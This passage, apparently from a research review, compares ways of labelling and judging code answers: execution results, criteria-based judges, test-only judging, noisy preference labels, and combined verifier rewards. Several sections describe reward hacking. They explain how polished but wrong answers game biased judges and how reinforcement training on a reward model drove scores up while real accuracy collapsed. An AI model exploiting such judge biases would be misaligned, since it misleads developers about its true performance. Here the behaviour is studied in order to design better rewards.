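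The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations from volunteers and 15 recruited experts over five months in 2025. They kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run. In the resulting benchmark, BigCodeReward, a judge gets the user's requests and the two final answers, and must choose A, B or a tie. When execution results are included, the judge also gets text output, error logs or screenshots.

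Fifteen models were tested with and without the results. Thirteen agreed with the voters more often when they had the results, and two less often. The table shows five of the fifteen, with separate scores for problem solving, which covers algorithms and logic.

| Judge | All topics, code only | All topics, with results | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
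| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

Execution results affected more than the judges' beliefs about correctness. A screenshot of a web page shows whether the page works and whether it is attractive, so it can alter both $q$ and $d$. The voters had also seen this output, so some of the improvement may come from judges seeing the same page as the voters rather than from recognizing working code better. Seeing the results might also have changed how often judges declared ties, which would affect agreement too.

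The scores by topic help to separate these explanations. Zhuo and colleagues write that gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, but their own table doesn't bear this out. Averaging the published changes gives:

| Topic | All 15 judges | Without the two InternVL3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +10.2 points | +13.7 points |
| Problem solving | +6.5 | +6.8 |
| Scientific computing | +5.4 | +6.9 |
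| Games | +2.9 | +5.4 |
| Web design | +0.9 | +3.4 |
| Creative coding | −0.2 | +2.9 |

Web design and creative coding gained the least from execution results, though they should have gained the most if judges had used the results mainly to see which program looked nicer. Problem solving, where the output is usually text and looks count for little, gained about seven points. This is the best evidence in the study that execution results help judges assess correctness and not only appearance. Diagrams are a special case because both their correctness and their appearance are hard to judge from the source code.

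The results for the two InternVL3 models fit this interpretation. The models lost 13 to 21 points on web design, games and creative coding, but gained 4 to 5 on problem solving. They probably handled the screenshots badly and the text output well. A developer using such a judge could give it the text output without the screenshots.

Even the best judge disagreed with about a third of the votes. It worked from initial screenshots, while the voters could use the program. Some of the disagreement must also be unavoidable, since people often disagree about code, as the annotators in Mittal and colleagues' study did.

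### Changing the weights instead of the evidence

A judge that disagrees with voters after seeing the same output may value different things. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this without retraining the judge. They first had an ordinary judge label a fifth of BigCodeReward and explain its choices. Another model then proposed reasons for the human votes on the same pairs, based partly on the voters' ratings of separate aspects. The third step was to compare the two sets of reasons and write general advice about things people care about that the judge tends to miss or exaggerate.

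The improved judge applies that advice to new pairs of answers. It lists criteria for the task, such as whether a button works or how closely a page matches the request, and decides which answer is better on each. If the answers tie on a criterion, the judge tries narrower ones. It then repeats every comparison with the order of the answers swapped, drops any criterion on which its verdict changes, and weighs the rest to choose an answer.

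With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, agreement with voters on the remaining pairs rose from 60.4% to 66.3%. Zhuo and colleagues happened to measure the same 5.9-point gain, from 56.0% to 61.9%, when they gave that model execution results. CriterAlign's baseline already used those results where they existed, so CriterAlign's gain came from handling the same evidence differently.

Not all of the improvement comes from changing how the judge weighs the criteria. Comparing answers criterion by criterion may also improve the judge's beliefs about them by helping it notice errors, and the swap check removes position bias. Li and colleagues report that the advice made a separate contribution. But a model inferred the reasons for people's votes after the fact, so some of those reasons may be plausible but wrong.

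Tuning a judge to match human votes can also make it give less weight to correctness. Mittal and colleagues found that language-model judges of code completion weigh correctness more heavily than developers do. Tuning one to match developers would therefore move it towards clarity, and its score on a correctness benchmark could fall.

### Hiding the code

A more drastic way to stop presentation from affecting a judge is to hide the answers from it. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a programming task, a few tests and the results of two programs on every test, but not the programs themselves. Claude Opus 5 had written the tests after reading both programs, looking for inputs on which they might behave differently. The judge was told to check each expected result against the task, because a test may be wrong, and to weigh how serious each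 failure was. It was also told that a single failure that revealed a misreading of the task should outweigh several failures in rare cases.

Both programs in every pair in this experiment were faulty, so neither could be preferred simply for being correct. Another Claude model had labeled the better program in each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs where it was confident and its choice had passed more hidden tests. They used 100 pairs and presented each in both orders.

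With about 2.5 tests per pair, the judge was right 86% of the time without the code and 85% with it. In a second version, where the test writer's prompt repeatedly stated whether the judge would see the code, the figures were 88% and 87%. The margins of error are about five points, so seeing the code made no detectable difference.

That shows how well a few carefully chosen tests can compare two answers, even when both are wrong. It doesn't show that hiding the code protects a judge from style. All the programs came from one family of models, Code Llama, chosen partly to keep the style similar. Since $d$ was already near zero, there was almost nothing for hiding the code to remove. A proper test would put a polished program with a serious fault against a plain one with a minor fault.

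Hiding the code also has a drawback. When both programs are correct, no valid test distinguishes them, so the judge can only answer that it is uncertain. It can't reward the more readable program because it isn't shown the code.

### Measuring both weights

None of the studies discussed here measures the weights a judge gives to correctness and presentation both before and after it receives an execution result or verified answer. Accuracy alone can't show whether these weights changed, because a judge that becomes more certain which response is correct and a judge that gives correctness more weight will produce the same labels on most pairs.

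An experiment could separate the two explanations. The researcher would take right and wrong programs in several styles, as in RM-Bench, and show the judge every combination with and without test results. The judge would also give a probability that each program is correct, in a separate call so that the question doesn't influence its choice. The researcher could then use these probabilities to estimate $a$ and $b$ in each condition.

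Seeing execution results might well change how a judge weighs correctness against presentation. The judge could infer from a prompt full of test results that the developer cares about tests, and value correctness more. It might then neglect readability even in pairs where both programs pass. The evidence from BigCodeReward can't rule this out, because it shows how often judges agreed with people but not how they weighed one quality against another.

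### Should correctness decide?

The case for letting correctness decide is strongest for code that someone will run without reading. A wrong program is of little use to that person, however clear its comments are. Presentation is also easier to fix, since a user can ask for comments but may never notice a bug. It is easier to fake as well, because writing "correct code" above a faulty function is much easier than passing a good hidden test.

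On the other side, there is evidence that experienced developers would reject some code that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches that five AI models wrote for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into a project. The maintainers knew that each patch had passed automated tests, but not whether a model or a person had written it.

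The published figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed. They would have merged only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, so maintainers' decisions vary a good deal. METR adjusts for this by dividing the AI rate by the human rate, and concludes that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

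Maintainers rejected patches for incorrect code as well as poor presentation. They gave three main reasons: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are correctness errors that the tests missed, so they are a reason to improve the tests, not to give style more weight. METR found that many patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests but did not solve the central problem, whereas more of the later Claude Opus 4's patches were faulted only for quality.

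The study also supports using tests as a first filter. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. By their standards, passing was close to necessary but far from sufficient. So when one patch passes and the other fails, it is reasonable to let the tests decide, at least on a benchmark that people have screened for unfair tests.

When two patches to the same issue both pass the tests, maintainers may still accept one and reject the other. If they would merge 37% of passing patches and their decisions on the two patches were independent, this would happen in 47% of such pairs. The true share is probably lower because some issues are harder than others, but labels that record only test results would treat all these pairs as ties.

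METR's figures probably overstate how much quality should count when training a model. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes would give maintainers more to object to.

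Part of the disagreement arises because "presentation" covers very different things. Readable structure and respect for a project's conventions save maintainers work, while a confident tone, unused functions and a comment declaring the code correct do not. A developer who wants labels to match maintainers' decisions should give some weight to the first group and none to the second, but an ordinary preference label combines them all in a single choice. METR's reviewers recorded a reason for each rejection, and voters on BigCodeArena could mark which answer was better for correctness, maintainability or design. With such records, a developer can change the balance between correctness and presentation without collecting the labels again.

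## Effects on training and on choosing among answers

More accurate labels are worth obtaining only if they lead to better models or better choices among answers. Peng and colleagues ran DPO on labels from a reward model combined with checks. These runs mostly produced better models, but none of the checks tested a program or a calculation. The harm from wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors are random or all favor the same kind of answer.

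### Random errors

Suppose that error-free labels would favor answer A over answer B with probability $p$, and that chance then flips a share $e$ of all labels. A recorded label favors A if the true label was A and survived, or was B and flipped:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The preference keeps its direction as long as the judge's error rate $e$ is below one half, but its margin shrinks to $1 - 2e$ times its original size. At 65% accuracy, 0.3 of the margin remains, and at 75% accuracy, 0.5 remains, so ten more points of accuracy increase the margin by two-thirds. *ROPO* (2024) proves that a model trained to the optimum with DPO reproduces these weakened preferences.

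Extra labels can make up for random errors. When the true preference is close to even, the number of labels needed to detect it is proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the labels' error rate. Labels that are 65% accurate therefore require about 11 times as many as perfect labels would, and labels that are 75% accurate require 4 times as many.

If correctness decides every label, then $p = 1$ whenever exactly one answer is right. The score difference in a reward model fitted to such pairs converges to $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 0.62 when 65% of the labels are accurate and 1.10 when 75% are. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same limit for DPO, divided by the constant $\beta$. Without errors the difference would keep growing, so a few flipped labels also limit overconfidence.

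Experiments suggest that DPO tolerates random labeling errors well. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), a model trained on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless chats had a win rate of 84.5% with the original labels, 81.8% with 20% of them flipped, and 79.6% with 40% flipped. On a second dataset, flipping 40% lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5%. Both drops at 40% were about five points, even though unflipped labels outnumbered flipped ones by only three to two.

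*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that corrects for a known rate of flipped preference labels, and reports that the loss helps when errors are common. In the 2025 comparison, a loss of the same name did no better than ordinary DPO, and its win rate was 79.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped. The correction also assumes that errors are equally likely in every pair, which is false for a judge that favors good presentation.

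### Errors that follow presentation

Suppose two hypothetical judges are both right on 70% of pairs. One makes random errors, while the other favors polished answers. In half of the pairs, the wrong answer looks better than the correct one.

| Pairs | Random errors: accuracy | Margin kept | Favors polish: accuracy | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer looks better | 70% | 0.4 | 95% | 0.9 |
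| Wrong answer looks better | 70% | 0.4 | 45% | −0.1 |

The negative margin means that the labels train the model toward the wrong preference in half of the pairs, and adding more of these labels strengthens that preference.

A Bradley-Terry reward model with one term for correctness and one for polish gives 0.85 points for correctness and none for polish when fitted to the labels with random errors. When fitted to the biased labels, it gives 1.37 points for correctness and 1.57 for polish. The biased labels carry more information about correctness because the biased judge is nearly always right when the correct answer looks better. But if a developer trains a model on the scores from the reward model fitted to biased labels, a model that can't solve a problem can still gain 1.57 points by adding headings, comments and a confident explanation to a wrong answer.

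Reinforcement learning can push such errors much further than a fixed set of labels would. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, trained models on mathematics problems using only a reward model's scores. On problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of problems, was about 75% at step 50 and almost zero by step 150. On problems with easily checked answers, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, but it shows that scores can rise while accuracy falls almost to zero. DPO on fixed pairs is less exposed to this, because the model in training gets no reward for finding new answers that the judge scores too highly.

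### Function labels from tests and from a judge

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on labels from execution and on labels from a judge. They labeled individual functions because most of the functions in a program that fails its tests may still be correct.

They prepared the data in four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter coding model split reference solutions into several functions each. The researchers kept only the versions that still passed the original tests.
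2. The same model wrote four to six test inputs per function, and running the reference function supplied the expected outputs.
3. The model they wanted to train filled in the function bodies, eight times per problem.
4. They put each new function into the reference program, so that a fault elsewhere couldn't affect the result, and ran its tests.

The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for training, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. They added a second loss that rewards or penalizes each function separately.

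The execution labels seem accurate. The tests rejected 92.6% of nearly 28,000 deliberately altered reference functions. The researchers also substituted reference versions for some of the functions in failing programs. This repaired 74.9% of the programs when they replaced the functions that had failed their tests, 32.9% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen functions, and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed.

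For the comparison, GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and predicted, without seeing the test results, whether the function would pass. On a sample of 88,469 functions, its labels agreed with execution for 73.2% of all functions, 94.1% of the failing ones and only 52.2% of the passing ones. Like the judges that Crupi and colleagues studied, it often judged correct code to be wrong.

The overall figure overstates the judge's performance, because the sample had about as many failing functions as passing ones. In the training set, passing functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. If the judge's error rates were the same on that set, agreement would be about 64%, and more than half of the functions it marked as failing would have passed.

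The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct with each set of labels, keeping all other settings the same.

| Labels used in training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench Full | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.1% | 10.0% | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Test verdicts on whole programs | 11.5% | 11.6% | 36.7% | 87.8% |
| Same, plus function labels from execution | 12.8% | 12.7% | 36.7% | 87.8% |
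| Same, plus function labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 9.5% | 11.2% | 35.4% | 86.0% |

The model did worse on all four benchmarks with the judge's labels than with no function labels. On MBPP+, a set of simple tasks, it scored 63.5% with the judge's labels and 63.0% with the execution labels.

The differences are small in absolute terms. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the four models solved 15, 17, 19 and 14 of them. Nechnech and colleagues repeated the comparison between whole-program labels and execution labels with three random seeds, and execution labels gave better results each time on the two hardest benchmarks. They report no repeated runs for the judge's labels, so the harm from those labels is less certain than the benefit of execution labels.

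Much of that benefit came from programs that passed their original tests but contained a function that failed its own tests. When the researchers ignored the function labels that conflicted with the verdict on the whole program, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to 11.5%.

The study supports the view that more accurate labels produce better models, at least for one small model and one fairly weak judge. Farrag's results suggest that a stronger judge might do much better on functions this short. The study also did not test a judge that could see the test results. Such a judge would mostly have copied the tests' verdicts, so a developer might not need it.

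### Rewarding the check directly

A developer who can reliably check answers can skip preference labels and reward the model for passing the check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert considers this method complementary to preference tuning, saying that preference tuning mainly shapes style and often relies on noisier data, while verifiable rewards raise performance in domains with checkable answers.

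Errors in the check weaken training in a familiar way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, they scale the training signal by

$$J = s - w$$

where $s$ is the share of correct answers that pass and $w$ the share of wrong ones. Statisticians call this Youden's index. It equals the factor $1 - 2e$ for labels made from the same tests with a coin to break ties. With the earlier rough estimates for SWE-bench Verified, both come to 0.66. Turning verdicts into preference labels therefore adds nothing by itself on such pairs.

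According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mainly slow learning when $J$ is positive, but when $J$ is negative, training amplifies wrong answers until they dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary between these outcomes was at zero, as predicted.

GPT-5.4 mini's function labels have a $J$ of 0.46, yet they seem to have made the model trained on them worse. One possible reason is that KTO marks each function as good or bad on its own, so a general tendency to reject code doesn't cancel out as it does in reinforcement learning, which usually compares several attempts at the same problem. The judge's mistakes were also probably not random.

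The main argument for direct rewards is that comments and a confident tone can't change a test result. Direct rewards also avoid the cost of running a judge and the judge's bias toward its own outputs. Their weakness is that when all attempts at a problem pass, or all fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight independent attempts, this happens 43% of the time when the model's success rate is 90%, and 66% of the time when it is 5%. A pass-or-fail reward also gives no credit for readable code, which mattered to the maintainers in METR's study.

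Training with checks that reject many correct answers can even make a model worse. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems chosen because a rule-based program had failed to match the answers to the reference. With that program as the only reward, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks fell from 48.2% to 47.4%.

### Combining the check with a judge

Many developers now use both tests and learned judges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a hybrid verifier as one that runs tests and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution as the main reward wherever it takes few resources, supplemented by other signals. It cites Posterior-GRPO, a method that gives the preference reward only if the code runs successfully.

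Tao and colleagues compared the options on mathematics. Their combined reward first sorts a model's attempts by whether the rule-based program accepts them. It then ranks the attempts within each group by a reward model's score. If $u$ is an attempt's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its group, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the program rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it accepts} \end{cases}$$

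With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer can't score higher than an accepted one, however polished it is.

| Reward used in training | Easy to check: standard tests | Easy to check: hard-to-grade tests | Hard to check: standard tests | Hard to check: hard-to-grade tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
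| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Rule-based program only | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B prompted to verify answers | 58.1% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| Program and reward model combined | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The first half of each column heading describes the training problems. The combined reward did best in every column. On the standard tests, the prompted judge did about as well as the program alone after training on easy-to-check problems, and much better after training on hard-to-check ones. On the hard-to-grade tests, the judge did clearly better than the program after training on easy-to-check problems, but almost the same after training on hard-to-check ones. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-grade tests, so those scores include some grading errors.

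The gain depends on how developers combine the signals. Adding the two scores, with three different weights, gave between 55.9% and 58.7% on the standard tests, no real improvement over the program alone. The combined method also gives extra weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary most. Without this weighting it still reached 60.8%, so keeping the two groups apart explains much of the gain. Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, perhaps because some of the rejected answers were correct or nearly so.

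In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used execution results to train the judge itself, labeling records of agents' work on software bugs by running tests. The judge, from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reads the full record of an agent's work on a bug and outputs the probability that the patch fixes the bug, without running anything.

They then trained a coding agent with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 51.8% of tasks after training with test verdicts and 54.8% after training with verdicts plus the scorer. The difference is only 15 tasks, but the combination also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. On those four, results with the scorer alone and the tests alone differed by at most 1.3 points. A scorer trained on test verdicts can do this well because random errors in the verdicts partly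 average out over many examples, but it will still learn any consistent errors.

Scorers that are about equally good at choosing among answers can have very different effects as training rewards. An earlier pair of scorers raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick one patch from many. As training rewards, however, one gave steady progress and the other made training collapse. The scorer that caused the collapse often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones, and its probabilities were about three times less reliable. Such errors can matter more in training, which uses every score, than in selection, which depends only on which attempt scores highest.

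### Choosing the best of several answers

Choosing among answers needs no training, but it gives a judge more chances to be wrong. If one of 32 answers is correct and the judge compares them in a knockout tournament, the correct answer must win five comparisons in a row. A judge that is right in 90% of pairs picks the correct answer only 59% of the time, and one that is right in 80% picks it 33% of the time.

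Comparing every answer with every other tolerates more judging errors, since the correct answer can lose a comparison and still win the most. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (*ExPairT-LLM*, 2026) calculate that a judge with 90% accuracy per pair would find the correct answer among 25 or more wrong ones at least 89% of the time. They assume that the judge's errors are independent and that it chooses at random between two wrong answers. A judge that favors polish breaks both assumptions, because the most polished wrong answer will win nearly all its comparisons.

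Scoring answers separately has a similar problem. If each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of getting a top score, there is a 71% chance that at least one of 24 will. Shum and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at choosing among answers as the number of candidates grew.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges that ran no code. Each judge chose among ten answers by the same model, one of which was the model's default answer. They measured helpfulness as

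$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

where each $p$ is the success rate with the judge's choice, the default answer or the best available answer. A negative value means that the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

On code, most judges had negative values, and larger judges were no better. On mathematics, larger judges helped more, but none reliably beat a simple majority vote on the final answer. The researchers read more than 100 of the judges' critiques. In some, the judge gave a high score to an answer with real mistakes because it was easy to follow. In others, the judge asked for small style changes that led the model to spoil a correct answer. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date. TIR-Judge and ARBITER, which run code, did improve program selection.

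Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen use execution to give the judge an easier question. Their system runs 25 candidate programs on five inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs. For each pair of groups, the system shows the judge the task, the inputs and the two sets of outputs, and the judge picks the better set. For the two functions that look for the second-largest number, the judge would only have to choose between None and −5, without seeing the comments at this stage.

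The system then asks the judge whether the programs in the winning group are equivalent. If the judge names an input on which two of them should differ, the system runs both on that input to confirm, splits the group and repeats the process.

With OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge, 87% of comparisons on HumanEval were correct for one set of programs and 96% for another. Across 11 combinations of dataset and model, the system picked a correct program 13 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. Choosing the largest group instead of using the judge lowered the score on HumanEval by 24.6 points, and skipping the equivalence check lowered it by 7.7.

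Part of the lead may come from o1-mini being stronger than the models that wrote the candidates. But the method also helped when one model did every step. On LiveCodeBench, o1-mini's success rate rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.4% to 92.9%. The main experiments count only tasks that have both correct and incorrect candidates, so their success rates don't apply to all tasks.

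### Costs

Comparing every pair of 10 answers takes 45 judge calls, and 25 answers take 300, not counting repeats with the answers in the opposite order. Scoring each answer once takes 10 or 25 calls but gives worse choices. When the answers are programs, running them first can remove the need for most of the comparisons. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen needed an average of 25.7 calls for 25 programs because many of the programs gave identical outputs.

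Judges that only read also need more computation when the material is long. A scorer limited to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) could process only 12.5% of the agent records that Shum and colleagues collected, while a limit of 128,000 covered 99.5%. Running tests on whole software projects is slow too, and Shum and colleagues name this as one of the limits on the scale of reinforcement learning for such tasks.

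For short programs, preparing the tests takes most of the computing time. Nechnech and colleagues used about 78 GPU-hours to build one training set: 24 to split the solutions, 43 to write the tests and 11 to generate the candidate programs. Writing the tests took about 11 seconds of GPU time per function, and running them requires only ordinary processors. The split solutions and the tests can be reused for other models.

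Longer reasoning by the judge requires extra computation for every new answer, and it more than doubled the computation for Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 without tools cost far more per program than ARBITER, which runs code, but much of that gap probably comes from differences between the models. Good tests can be reused, so a developer can spread their cost over many answers to the same problems. If each problem has only one answer to label, a strong judge may be cheaper.
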